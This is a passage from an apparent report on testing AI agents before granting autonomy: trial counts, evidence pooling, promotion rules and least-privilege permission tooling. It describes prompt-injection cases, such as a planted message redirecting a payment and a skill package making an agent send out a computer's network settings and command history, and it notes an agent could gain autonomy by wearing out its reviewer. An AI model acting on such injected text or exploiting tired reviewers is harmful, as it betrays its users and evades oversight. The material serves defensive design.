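If the finance manager grants an activity "after its own test", she has to decide how long that test should be. Suppose she will let the agent schedule small payments alone if it gets fewer than 1 in 100 wrong. She would learn very little from ten correct payments in a row, because an agent that gets 1 in 10 wrong would do the same about a third of the time.

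### A test with no failures

Let *p* be the agent's failure rate and call each attempt at the task a trial. The agent succeeds at one trial with probability 1 − *p*. If trials are independent, it gets through *n* of them without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The manager sets *p* to the highest failure rate she would accept and makes the test long enough that an agent with that rate would pass at most 5% of the time:

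(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

She takes logarithms and divides by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

For a limit of 1%, this gives 298.07, so she needs 299 trials without a failure. For 0.1%, she needs 2,995. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gets the same numbers for tests of harmful output from AI models. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* uses the same formula for side effects in small medical trials. The "rule of three" is a shortcut. If nothing fails in *n* trials, the failure rate is probably below 3/*n*.

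The 5% is the chance that an agent right at the limit would pass. The chance that an agent that passed is over the limit is a different figure, because it also depends on how good the agent seemed beforehand. If the manager initially thinks failure rates of 1% and 0.5% are equally likely, then after 299 trials without a failure, the odds favour 0.5% by only about 4.5 to 1.

Kaur shows how to choose the odds based on how bad each mistake is. If trusting a bad agent is 100 times as bad as delaying a good one, the odds should be at least 100 to 1, which takes 915 clean trials in this example. The manager might therefore accept 299 trials for address corrections and want many more for payments.

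### Allowing a few failures

A zero-failure test also often rejects good agents. An agent that fails 0.5% of the time, half the 1% limit, would get through 299 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. The manager can allow a failure or two if she runs more trials.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed for a 1% limit | Chance of passing if the agent fails 0.5% of the time | Chance of passing if it fails 0.1% of the time |
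| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

The manager should choose a row before she starts. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control software trained by reinforcement learning, uses 45 trials with no failures or 77 with one for a looser standard, a 5% limit at 90% confidence. It suggests adding trials only when early results make a pass look feasible. This saves effort but makes the test easier to pass. If the manager plans on 299 trials but will extend the test to 473 if she sees one failure, an agent that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 7.6% chance of passing, not 5%.

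The agent's record on typed invoices also looks weaker by this standard. It got 9 of 900 wrong, which is exactly 1%, but an agent with a true failure rate of about 1.7% would do that well or better 5% of the time. The result supports a limit of 2% but not 1%.

### Six units or 40

Each unit needs its own test, so finer divisions require more trials. At the 1% limit, each unit needs 299 error-free trials, which comes to 1,794 for 6 units and 11,960 for 40. Software can score the agent on old invoices with known answers, but a person has to read its emails. If a person takes two minutes to check each trial, 6 units take about 60 hours and 40 take about 400.

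Testing more units also makes it more likely that at least one will pass by luck. If all 40 units are exactly at the limit, about two will still pass (40 × 0.05), and the chance that at least one passes is 87%. To reduce that chance to 5%, the manager would need 666 clean trials for each unit, or 26,640 in total.

This is probably more caution than she needs for routine work. A unit that passes by luck usually has a failure rate close to the limit, since an agent that fails 2% of the time passes 299 trials in a row only about once in 400 attempts. She could reserve the longer test for units where even a 1% failure rate would be expensive. She would also need stricter limits for steps the agent has to chain together.

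### Trials that count for less than one

These numbers assume that every trial is an independent example of the real work. Suppose the manager has 30 invoices and runs the agent on each one ten times. She has 300 results, but if the agent always succeeds or always fails on a given invoice, they provide only as much evidence as 30 trials. Thirty trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 9.5%.

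Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. If an agent attempts each of *M* tasks *N* times, the variance of its average success rate is

(*τ*² + *v*/*N*) / *M*

where *τ*² measures how much the tasks differ in difficulty and *v* measures how much luck affects repeated attempts at the same task. More attempts reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both.

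Repeated attempts at the same task help measure consistency. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *Making Agents More Consistent*, asked four models to turn each of 42 questions into a database query three times. Depending on the model, 38% to 74% of the questions didn't get three identical queries. Some of the differing queries may have been equally correct, but a single success on an invoice is still weak evidence that the agent will handle that invoice correctly every time.

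Different invoices can also resemble each other. Kaur applies a standard correction, dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of trials in each group and *r* is the correlation within groups. If the manager tests ten invoices from each of 30 suppliers and the correlation is 0.1, her 300 trials count as about 158 independent ones. Kaur treats this as a rough guide, but it's enough to show that the manager should prefer one invoice from each of 300 suppliers, if she has that many.

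The test also has to resemble the work. Kaur points out that a clean test result sets no upper limit on failures in use unless there is some reason to think the mix of cases in the test is like the mix in use. A clean result on a thousand typed invoices would give the manager no evidence about scanned ones.

Someone also has to look for failures. When a study reports that a drug caused no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. Similarly, a lack of complaints from suppliers doesn't reliably show that payments were correct, because a supplier who is paid twice may not mention it.

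### Rare and dangerous work

Some units will never produce 299 real examples. If the firm sees six genuine changes of bank account a year, collecting that many would take about 50 years. The manager can test the agent on invented requests, but these cover only the cases she thought of, and a real fraudster may try something else.

Kaur offers two ways to learn more from fewer trials. One is to count a more common event. A fraudulent change of account may be very rare, but the agent might skip the check on the sender much more often. The manager can count every skipped check as a failure, even if the request was genuine. A problem that happens once in 100 requests will show up in a test of feasible size.

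The other is to use harder tests. Suppose a skilled tester, given a day to trick the agent into changing an account, would succeed against 90% of vulnerable agents and 10% of sound ones. If the tester fails, the odds that the agent is sound improve ninefold. Two independent failures improve them 81-fold. By Kaur's calculation, an ordinary benchmark for a failure that occurs once in 1,000 prompts would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence as a single attempt.

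The 90% and 10% are illustrative, and a firm would have to estimate its own figures. It could estimate the first by having the tester try to trick an agent already known to be vulnerable. The second matters just as much, because if the tester can trick almost any agent, a success gives the manager little evidence about this one. The whole day counts as one trial, even if the tester sends 100 messages, because each message builds on the last.

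### Bundles that hide a weak part

The manager could save trials by testing a large unit as a whole. Suppose she tests "routine invoice processing" against a limit of 1%, and 90% of the work fails 0.1% of the time while the other 10% fails 8% of the time. The overall failure rate is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 8% = 0.89%

so the bundle meets the limit, even though a tenth of it fails at eight times the rate she would accept. If that tenth is foreign-currency invoices, a few suppliers will have a terrible time while the average looks fine.

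A larger test of the same kind doesn't help, because it only measures the same misleading average more precisely. The manager would need about 20,000 trials for a 50% chance of showing that a rate of 0.89% is below 1%. Milletarì and Kundu compare this kind of averaging to describing a fluid as a whole instead of by its molecules, which makes the overall behaviour clearer but loses the detail.

She can find the weak part with far fewer invoices if she knows where to look. If she checks 36 foreign-currency invoices, she has a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. A random sample would need about 360 invoices to include 36 foreign-currency ones. She should also read the failures she gets, because about 90% of them will come from the weak tenth.

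The overall rate also depends on the mix of work. If foreign-currency invoices grow from 10% to 12% of the total, the bundle's failure rate rises above 1%, even though the agent hasn't changed. If they reach 20%, it rises to 1.7%. A separate limit for each part would apply whatever the mix.

### Letting related units share evidence

Testing 40 units separately takes many trials, and testing them together hides the bad ones. Partial pooling avoids both extremes by giving each unit its own estimate, adjusted using data from related units. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses it to evaluate language models. It is especially useful when some units have far fewer trials than others.

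Statisticians do this with hierarchical models, which treat the units' failure rates as draws from a common distribution. Zhou and Ji (2024), in *Bayesian Methods for Information Borrowing in Basket Trials*, explain the method for cancer trials that give one drug to patients with several types of tumour. In a common version, each group's rate, after a transformation that lets it take any value, follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², both estimated from all the groups' data. If *σ*² is zero, every group has the same rate and the model pools all the data. If *σ*² is very large, the model estimates each group separately. In between, it pulls each group's estimate towards the average, most strongly for groups with little data. American hospital ratings adjust the death rates of small hospitals in a similar way, as *Ranking hospitals when performance and risk factors are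 correlated* describes.

As a simplified example, suppose the manager counts the agent's record on related units as 200 extra trials with 2 failures and adds these same trials to each new unit's own results.

| The unit's own results | Failure rate on its own | Estimate after pooling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 failures in 50 trials | 0% | 0.8% |
| 3 failures in 50 trials | 6% | 2.0% |
| 60 failures in 1,000 trials | 6% | 5.2% |

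Pooling makes the first result much more informative. On their own, 50 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above 5.8%, but the borrowed evidence lowers that limit to about 1.9%. Pooling can also hide a weak unit. If the unit in the second result really fails 6% of the time, pooling has made its failure rate look a third as high as it is.

This can cause serious mistakes when most groups do well and a few don't. Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials*, simulated trials with five groups of 13 patients. They set each method to declare the drug effective 10% of the time when it worked in no group. When the drug worked in two, three or four of the five groups, a standard hierarchical model wrongly approved it for the others between 21.6% and 42.1% of the time, because results from the successful groups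 raised its estimates for the rest.

More cautious methods borrow only from groups with similar results. The most cautious version that Daniells and colleagues tested kept wrong approvals to 11.2% at worst, largely because it borrowed so little. When the drug worked in all five groups, it detected this in an average of 89.8% of cases, only slightly more than the 88.0% for separate analysis.

Zhou and Ji still recommend borrowing where the drug's mechanism gives reason to expect similar results. They also warn that a trial with only a few groups gives a poor estimate of *σ*², so researchers may not be able to tell from the data how much borrowing is safe. A firm with six units has the same problem. The finance manager could reasonably share evidence between typed invoices from two domestic suppliers, but not between typed and scanned ones.

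Full pooling is worse when the groups differ in size. *Bayesian and frequentist approaches to sequential monitoring for futility* mentions a cancer trial whose groups ranged from 4 to 26 patients. If such groups respond differently, the pooled result mostly describes the largest ones.

Partial pooling is therefore better for deciding what to test next than for granting autonomy. If a unit has 50 clean trials and related units have done well, it is a promising candidate for 249 more trials. A unit that could lose the firm a lot of money should have to qualify for autonomy on its own results.

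### How many activities show that a doctor is ready

Medical educators also ask how much evidence they need, and a recent answer looks much less demanding. Schumacher, Sklansky and Rissmiller (2026), in *Use of entrustable professional activities for reliable overall entrustment decisions*, collected 166,077 ratings of 4,250 residents at 48 American pediatric programs over three academic years. Twice a year, each program's competency committee rated how much supervision a resident needed on the 17 entrustable professional activities (EPAs) for general pediatrics. Schumacher and colleagues found that 6 EPAs gave a generalizability coefficient of 0.8 and 12 gave 0.9.

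A generalizability coefficient is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the people being compared. In its simplest form, it is

*G* = *σ*²ₚ / (*σ*²ₚ + *σ*²ₑ/*n*)

where *σ*²ₚ is the variance between people, *σ*²ₑ is the variance that comes from which activity someone happens to assess, along with other noise, and *n* is the number of activities. A coefficient of 0.8 means that 80% of the variation in average scores comes from the residents themselves. If this simple formula fits the pediatric data, a coefficient of 0.8 from 6 EPAs implies 0.89 from 12, which agrees with the reported 0.9.

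The same formula gives a coefficient of only 0.4 for a single EPA. One activity is therefore a poor guide to a resident's overall readiness, and we should expect overall readiness to be a poor guide to any one activity. Schumacher and colleagues studied the overall decision of whether a resident is ready to practise unsupervised, and found that at graduation it took 9 to 13 EPAs to reach a coefficient of 0.9. They add that a curriculum may need more EPAs to make sure residents learn everything important.

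*Longitudinal Assessment of Resident Performance Using Entrustable Professional Activities*, an earlier study of 1,987 residents and the same 17 EPAs, gives a reason not to read the result as trust in each activity. Some activities, including quality improvement, behavioral and mental health, and moving patients to adult care, required more supervision than others throughout training. A resident could therefore be ready overall and still need supervision when treating a depressed teenager.

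The number of assessments needed also depends on what varies between them, such as the rater. *Implementation of core entrustable professional activities* (2026) found that, for medical students on an internal medicine placement, reaching a reliability of 0.8 took at least five assessments by five different raters. Five assessments by one lenient supervisor would not have been equivalent.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of coefficient for AI agents on 22 benchmarks. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its actions. The benchmarks ranked complete agents very reliably, with coefficients of 0.935 to 0.994, but the coefficients for ranking the underlying models were between 0.148 and 0.841. Adding similar tasks, even infinitely many, would have raised the model coefficients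 by at most 0.097, because the benchmarks had tried each model in too few scaffolds. The finance manager should therefore test the whole agent that her firm will use and give little weight to results for the same model in another company's scaffold.

To decide whether to trust her agent, she needs a limit on each unit's failure rate, not a generalizability coefficient. The coefficient measures how well a test distinguishes between candidates, and she has only one agent. A test could rank ten agents perfectly even if all ten were too unreliable to use. If all ten were equally excellent, the coefficient would be zero however many trials she ran, because there would be no differences to detect.

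### The Digital Apprentice's rules for promotion

In *The Digital Apprentice* (June 2026), Weber and Taneja propose collecting this evidence during ordinary work instead of in a separate test. Each skill starts at a stage where the agent only observes. Once a person authorizes it, the skill moves to the sandbox tier and can then progress to draft and autonomous. These three tiers roughly correspond to shadow, assist and full on the trust gradient.

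The main measure is the correction rate, the share of outputs that a person had to correct. Weber and Taneja divide the outputs for each skill into windows, *W*, of *N* consecutive outputs, and define

*ρ*(*W*) = corrections in *W* / outputs in *W*

After the sandbox, a skill moves up a tier only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier: *ρ*(*W*ₜ) < *ρ*(*W*ₜ₋₃).
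- The correction rate is low enough in absolute terms: *ρ*(*W*ₜ) ≤ *τ*_corr.
- If the firm has a validated way to score quality, at least a proportion *p* of the outputs reach an acceptable score, *Q*(*x*) ≥ *τ*.
- A person authorizes the promotion, and the system records it.

Demotion is easier than promotion. A skill loses its tier automatically if *ρ*(*W*) > *ρ*_demote, or if an uncertainty score above *u*_max indicates that the agent's inputs have become too unlike those it has seen before. To regain the tier, the skill has to meet the conditions for promotion again and get a new authorization. This asymmetry is sensible because a wrong demotion leads to some extra reviewing, while a wrong promotion could cost the firm money.

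The improvement condition would always block promotion for an agent that needed no corrections in either window, because 0 is not less than 0. A firm that adopts the scheme should treat a clean record as meeting the condition.

Weber and Taneja also leave the window size and the thresholds to the user, and small windows are unreliable. With windows of 50 outputs and a threshold of 2%, an agent that fails 5% of the time would meet the threshold 28% of the time. With several windows a month, it would soon do so by chance. The finance manager could avoid this by requiring the same 299 clean outputs she would want from a separate test.

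### Few corrections, or few checks

The correction rate depends on the reviewer as well as the agent. If the agent fails 5% of the time and the reviewer catches 80% of its mistakes, the correction rate is 4%. If the reviewer gets bored and catches only 20%, the rate falls to 1%. The agent hasn't changed, but it now meets the condition for improvement and probably the one for a low correction rate, so it could gain autonomy by wearing out its reviewer.

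Weber and Taneja acknowledge this weakness and recommend monitoring reviewers and occasionally planting errors for them to find. In a later paper, they propose tracking how long each reviewer takes to decide, how often they reject something and how often they open the evidence. If a reviewer approves things within seconds, never opens the evidence and rejects nothing for a quarter, the system stops accepting new automated procedures for that kind of work without a person's review.

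A quarter with no rejections could also mean that the agent is very good. The finance manager can tell the two apart by slipping wrong matches into the queue. If she plants 20 and the reviewer catches 16, she can estimate that the true failure rate is about 1.25 times the correction rate. If she plants 59 and all of them are caught, the reviewer probably misses fewer than 5%, by the zero-failure formula. The planted errors have to look like real ones, since anyone can catch an obvious error.

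The evidence for the Digital Apprentice is thin. Weber and Taneja ran a pilot with 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, and one language model scored another's answers on six qualities, such as grounding and actionability. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system learned an expert's methods. It fell to 0.930 when the topics changed and recovered to 0.957 when the system switched technique. They report no confidence intervals or significance tests and present the pilot as an illustration. The pilot measured answer quality and didn't test whether skills promoted under the rules are safe to leave unsupervised.

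Other schemes have similar rules and gaps. *Soei* (2026) proposes that coding agents earn autonomy for each class of task by passing a fixed set of tests, and lose it automatically if a model upgrade makes the results worse. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working system for running scientific computing jobs. Its agents can read files and edit the user's own work without approval, but a person approves every job they submit. Letting agents take an action such as resubmitting a repaired job without approval would require evidence that they can do it reliably without correction, which the system is still collecting.

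### When to split a unit

Splitting a unit pays if it saves more work than it creates. Weber and Taneja's later paper has a formula for deciding when to replace an agent's reasoning with a fixed script, and it adapts well to this decision. Splitting off part of a unit for lighter supervision saves work if

*N* × *c*_R > *c*_A + *N* × *c*_M + *c*_K

where *N* is the number of items the firm expects before the agent or the work changes, *c*_R is the cost of reviewing one item closely, *c*_A is the cost of the test, *c*_M is the cost per item of lighter supervision and *c*_K is the cost of keeping the new unit's description and records up to date.

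Suppose all invoices are at assist, and the manager is considering moving the typed ones to autonomous-sampled. The firm gets 900 of these a month and expects a new model in six months, so *N* is 5,400. A close review takes one minute, while checking one invoice in 20 takes an average of 0.05 minutes per invoice. The test takes 600 minutes and the upkeep 360. The split would save 5,400 minutes of close review and require 1,230 minutes for sampling, the test and upkeep, so it is clearly worthwhile.

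For a foreign supplier that sends five invoices a month, she could save at most 30 minutes, but the test would still take 600. Collecting 299 of the supplier's invoices would also take five years. Those invoices should stay at assist, along with other work that the agent hasn't proved it can do.

The formula counts only time, so it would never justify a separate unit for changing bank accounts. That split is worth making because one fraudulent change could lose more money than years of reviewing would cost.

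The manager should split a unit when its parts need different levels of supervision and the split either prevents a serious loss or saves more work than it takes to test and maintain. Any part with too little evidence to pass its own test stays at the closer level of supervision.

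## Turning units into permissions that software can enforce

Even when the finance manager has evidence for every activity in her bundle, an engineer has to configure the software. The accounting system has logins, tools and fields, which rarely correspond one to one with units of autonomy. For example, it has no setting called "schedule payments under $500 to known suppliers".

The table shows the tools that five of the accounts agent's units need. Where a unit needs only part of what a tool can do, the cell gives the limit.

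| Unit | Read inbox | Look up order | Record match | Read supplier | Update supplier | Create payment | Send email |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Match invoices to orders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | | | |
| Correct addresses and phone numbers | Yes | | | Yes | Address and phone fields | | |
| Schedule small payments | | Yes | | Yes | | Under $500, known supplier | |
| Ask for a missing order number | Yes | | | Yes | | | Fixed template |
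| Change a bank account | Yes | | | Yes | Draft only | | |

Every unit needs at least three tools, and all five read supplier records. Two units use "Update supplier", each with a different limit. Giving the agent all seven tools all the time is the easiest way to get all five units working, but it also lets the agent create payments while it is supposed to be matching invoices.

The mismatch is worse for coding agents. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes an agent with three tools that read, write and edit files, and a fourth, bash, that runs any command. The agent could use bash to run tests, install software or delete a database, so a rule that allows or blocks bash entirely is of little use.

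### From the whole account to a single payment

The coarsest control is the account. If a firm gives its agent a clerk's login, the agent can do whatever the clerk can. Noyan observes in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that companies typically give an agent every credential its role might need and leave them all in place for every task. Giving the agent a separate login without access to payroll is an easy improvement.

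The next level is the tool, where the engineer chooses which tools the agent can call. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audits common frameworks for building agents and finds that they provide this control but don't check individual calls by default. An agent with an "update supplier" tool can therefore change any field of any supplier.

A tool can be divided into operations, such as reading, changing or deleting. Many online services control operations through OAuth, a standard way to connect an app to an account without giving the app the password. When someone connects an agent to Gmail, Google shows a login page and the access the agent is requesting. If the user agrees, Google issues a token, a temporary credential that works only for certain "scopes". Each scope covers a group of operations, such as everything needed to read a calendar. In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and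 colleagues (2025) counted 79 operations and 10 scopes for Gmail, and 247 operations and 84 scopes for Slack.

A scope usually doesn't restrict the arguments of a call. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues point out in *PAuth* that OAuth grants permission to make transfers in general, while the user's task may imply only "transfer $100 to Bob". Two of the accounts agent's most important limits, on which fields it may edit and how much it may pay, require rules about arguments. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends also limiting the data that a tool returns. Matching an invoice might require the supplier's name but not its bank account number, so the tool could leave the number out.

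The narrowest permissions also expire with the task. In a guide from OpenFGA, an open-source authorization system, the agent starts with no permissions. When a task begins, the system records which tools the task may call and, if necessary, limits the targets, the number of calls and the time allowed. The user can extend a grant to a whole session or to everything the agent does. Before each call, the system checks that the task has permission and that the agent is assigned to it. If the application has its own user permissions, the system also checks that the user has access. When the task ends, the system deletes the task's grants.

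If the accounts agent worked this way, the task "pay invoice 1047" would come with permission to create one payment to one supplier. The agent couldn't mistakenly use that permission during the next task.

### How ToolFence turns a request into limits

A firm can't have an engineer work out which permissions each task needs, invoice by invoice. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) automate this work in *ToolFence*. Their main concern is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. In their example, a user asks an agent to pay $100 to a company called BillPay, and a planted message tells the agent to pay Mallory instead. Both payments use the same tool and the same amount, so a rule about either would not stop the attack.

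ToolFence works as follows:

1. Before the agent reads anything, a separate language model receives the user's request and a trusted description of the tools. It sees no emails, web pages or files, so an attacker has nowhere to plant instructions for it.
2. This model writes a list of narrow grants. Each one specifies a tool, a maximum number of uses and where each sensitive argument must come from. The value may have to match the request exactly, or it may have to come from a particular field that a particular tool returned. The agent may choose harmless arguments itself. In the example, the grant covers one payment of $100 to BillPay.
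3. Ordinary code replaces the model's description of each tool's effects with the trusted one, so the model can't label a payment as a harmless lookup.
4. The agent starts work. Each time it proposes a call, code checks the tool, the arguments, the stage of the task and the number of uses left. The payment to BillPay goes through and uses up the grant. The payment to Mallory fails the check, and so would a second payment to BillPay.
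5. If the agent needs something the list omitted, such as a file search, another isolated model reviews the proposed call. If it approves, the code adds a grant for exactly that call, and the agent has to propose the call again.

Text that the agent reads during a task counts only as data. It can supply a value that an existing grant requires, but it can't create a grant.

On AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt injection tests, ToolFence reduced the success rate of attacks on agents running the model Qwen3-max from 21.2% to zero. The share of tasks the agents completed without an attack fell only from 66.3% to 64.3%. ToolFence was less effective on AgentLAB, where the attacker spreads instructions over many records in a long task. It reduced the attack success rate there from 76.3% to 29.4%.

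Li and colleagues also measured how much each extra detail in a grant helps. They collected calls that agents had proposed, added some of their own, and counted how many of the unauthorized calls got through.

| What the grant specifies | Unauthorized calls allowed in banking tasks | Unauthorized calls allowed in tasks with a poisoned memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tool | 89.3% | 89.1% |
| Also the source of the arguments | 84.5% | 79.6% |
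| Also the stage of the task | 45.2% | 39.8% |
| Also the number of uses | 6.0% | 0% |

None of these limits blocked a legitimate call. The source of the arguments still matters, though. The large drops in the last two rows partly reflect how many wrong-stage and repeated calls Li and colleagues deliberately added. In a separate test on the model Llama 3.3 70B, removing the checks on arguments raised the rate of successful attacks from 5.1% to 24.0%.

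The same test shows why the fifth step is necessary. Without it, agents under attack completed 35.8% of their tasks, compared with 44.3% for the full system and 40.1% for agents with no protection. A list written before the work starts is often too short. But the reviewer is a weak point, because an attacker can make a harmful step look like a necessary part of the job. Checking one call at a time can also miss harm that builds up over several calls.

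All five unauthorized calls that passed every check came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as that of a "new landlord". Code can check where a value came from but not whether the person who supplied it was honest. A clerk who believes a criminal's email could likewise pass on a false bank account number, so someone at the firm still needs to phone the supplier.

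### Working out which permissions a unit needs

MiniScope works at the level of scopes and calculates the answer from each service's documentation. The agent submits a plan, and the software lists the scopes that would allow each planned call. It then sets *x*ₛ to 1 for each scope *s* that it selects and 0 for the rest, so as to

minimize Σ cost(*s*) × *x*ₛ

while making sure that at least one selected scope allows each call. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it allows. If the plan needs a scope the user hasn't granted, the software asks for it.

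The calculation is useful because the right scope is often hard to guess. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations are available through more than one route. Names can also mislead. For example, Outlook's "Mail.ReadWrite" doesn't include everything in "Mail.Read".

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on requests that a language model had written for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. For comparison, they asked other language models to choose the scopes. The commercial models found the least permissive sufficient set 70% to 83% of the time, and the open ones 20% to 34%. Zhu and colleagues also examined the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, and found that six requested more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested access to 50 operations when it needed only 32. The extra access let it change and delete emails,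 although the interface advertised only reading.

The set of scopes that allows the fewest operations isn't necessarily the safest, because a scope that only deletes files allows fewer operations than one that reads them in five different ways. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether there is only one best answer. Suppose one scope lets the accounts agent read every supplier's record and another lets it read and edit a single supplier's record. Either is enough to look up that supplier's phone number, but neither includes the other, so the finance manager has to decide which worries her less.

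*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines the packages of instructions and code that developers call skills. One package, "deep-work", records a user's work sessions and draws a chart of them. When a user asks only for the chart, the package's instructions also make the agent send the report to someone on Telegram and collect the computer's network settings and command history. *SkillScope* counts a sensitive action as over-privileged if the user's request doesn't authorize it or if the agent could complete the task without it. Sending a report may therefore be acceptable for one request and over-privileged for another, even within the same package.

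To find such actions, SkillScope maps the steps in a package, generates requests that would trigger them, and runs each request again with the suspicious action removed. In a test on 200 hand-labelled packages, it caught 95 of the 100 over-privileged ones and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 100. It then confirmed over-privileged actions in 6,590 of 68,312 public packages (about 10%). SkillScope can also rewrite a package so that a sensitive action runs only when the request requires it. This prevented 88.56% of the over-privileged actions in the test, and the agents still completed every legitimate task.

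These rewritten packages don't strictly enforce permissions, however, because the new conditions consist partly of written instructions, and the agent's own model decides whether they apply. A company that installs a rewritten package should still block the dangerous tools from outside the agent.

To run the removal test on the accounts agent, an engineer can replay old invoices with one permission switched off at a time. *Aletheia* (2026), which applies a similar test to coding agents, describes two ways the test can mislead. First, an agent that can work without either one of two permissions may still fail without both. For example, it might find a supplier's name in the order or in the supplier record, but it can't match the invoice without access to at least one of them. Second, a failed run doesn't prove that the missing permission was necessary, since the agent might have failed anyway.

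Another approach is to train the agent to grant fewer permissions. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) studies how agents that delegate parts of a task to subagents decide which tools and files each subagent gets. Records of successful work are poor training data for this, because they show what a subagent opened but not what it needed. Written skills are more informative, since they list the tools and files for each step. The researchers used skills to generate tasks with step-by-step procedures, had a model carry them out through subagents, and kept 2,871 of 4,413 records after another model checked them. They removed the procedures before training, so the trained model would have to infer the permissions from the task.

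They tested the result on ClawArena-Team, a benchmark for managing subagents. For the larger of two Qwen models, the precision of tool permissions rose from 59.9% to 73.3%, the precision of file permissions from 35.4% to 59.5%, and task completion from 45.0% to 56.6%. Even after training, the model still granted a good deal of unnecessary file access.

MiniScope is the only one of these methods that enforces its limits entirely in code, but it can't distinguish tool calls by their arguments. SkillScope and the training method make finer distinctions, but they rely on a language model to follow or choose them. For the accounts agent, an engineer could draft permissions with either of these two methods and then enforce them with ordinary rules.

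### Too many permissions and too few

*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can state what permissions it needs. Its benchmark, AuthBench, contains 120 realistic command-line tasks. Before starting each task, a model has to list the files it needs to read, write or run. Human reviewers checked the correct permissions for each task.

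Leading models often left out permissions the task required and requested others it never used, including some for sensitive files. A firm therefore can't correct the lists of permissions by making every model stricter or more lenient. More time to reason didn't help either. Each model became more consistent in its own kind of mistake, either granting too much or granting too little to finish the task.

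Yan and colleagues did better by separating the two jobs. The model first goes through the task and lists everything it might need, then checks whether the task justifies each entry. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that tended to request too little, and it reduced successful attacks for every model tested. The finance manager and her engineer could follow the same order, one writing a generous list for each unit and the other trying to strike entries from it.

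### Two older permission systems

Permissions that begin narrow can widen over time. Unix computers traditionally had one all-powerful account, root. In 1999 Linux divided root's power into separate permissions, so that a program that set the clock couldn't also read every file. One of them, CAP_SYS_ADMIN, was for system administration, which could mean almost anything. Kernel developers tended to use it for new features that fitted none of the other permissions. It came to cover mounting disks, setting the computer's name and many unrelated operations, and the Linux manual now describes it as "the new root".

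In 2020 developers created narrower permissions for some of these operations, including performance monitoring. Programs with CAP_SYS_ADMIN can still perform them, because taking that power away would break existing software. A catch-all permission is therefore much easier to prevent than to remove. When a developer adds a function to the accounting system, the firm shouldn't just put it under the nearest existing permission.

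Android's early permissions failed because users saw them too early. Until Android 6.0 in 2015, the phone listed every permission an app requested before installation, and the user had to accept them all or do without the app. In 2012, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the list while installing an app. Later versions prompt the user for sensitive permissions when the app first needs them, and the user can refuse one without losing the others.

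Agent connectors that request all their scopes when the user first links an account follow the older design. MiniScope follows the newer design and lets the user allow a scope once, for the session, or always. Asking later gives the user more context but can mean asking many more times.

### What prompts cost the people who answer them

In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, Zhu and colleagues estimated that 18% to 60% of requests to the agent would need confirmation, depending on how cautious the user was. One simulated user had to confirm four times as often when each operation needed its own permission as when MiniScope grouped operations into scopes.

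Citing Anthropic's account of an automatic approval mode for its coding agent, Li and colleagues report that users accept the vast majority of prompts. Most of the requests may be reasonable, so the high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

A survey of developers who use coding agents gives better evidence of inattention. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 of them how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Sixty-four percent did so often or very often for at least one type. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

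Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do this than those who didn't (70% compared with 43%). That difference remained after Wu, Wermke and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it probably isn't just because heavy users hear about more problems and also approve more actions. Teaching reviewers about the risks is therefore unlikely to be enough.

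These are people's own estimates of their behaviour, and the sample wasn't representative. The survey still has two useful results for a firm writing permissions. One is that developers who inspected code changes line by line were less likely to approve four of the most sensitive types of action without careful review. Staff might look more closely at a prompt that shows the old and new bank account numbers side by side than at one that reads "Allow update supplier?"

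The developers rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in these ratings, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. If every clerk in the accounts department sets the agent's permissions, the settings may depend more on the clerk than on the danger of the work. It would be better for the finance manager to set them once for everybody.

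Writing good permissions also takes effort, and firms tend to postpone it. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports a survey that asked 1,100 IT and security decision-makers to name their two main controls for AI. About a quarter chose defining what an agent may do, which made it the least common answer. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio says firms don't want to disrupt a useful agent, so they plan to restrict it once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes."

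### Fine permissions or a sandbox

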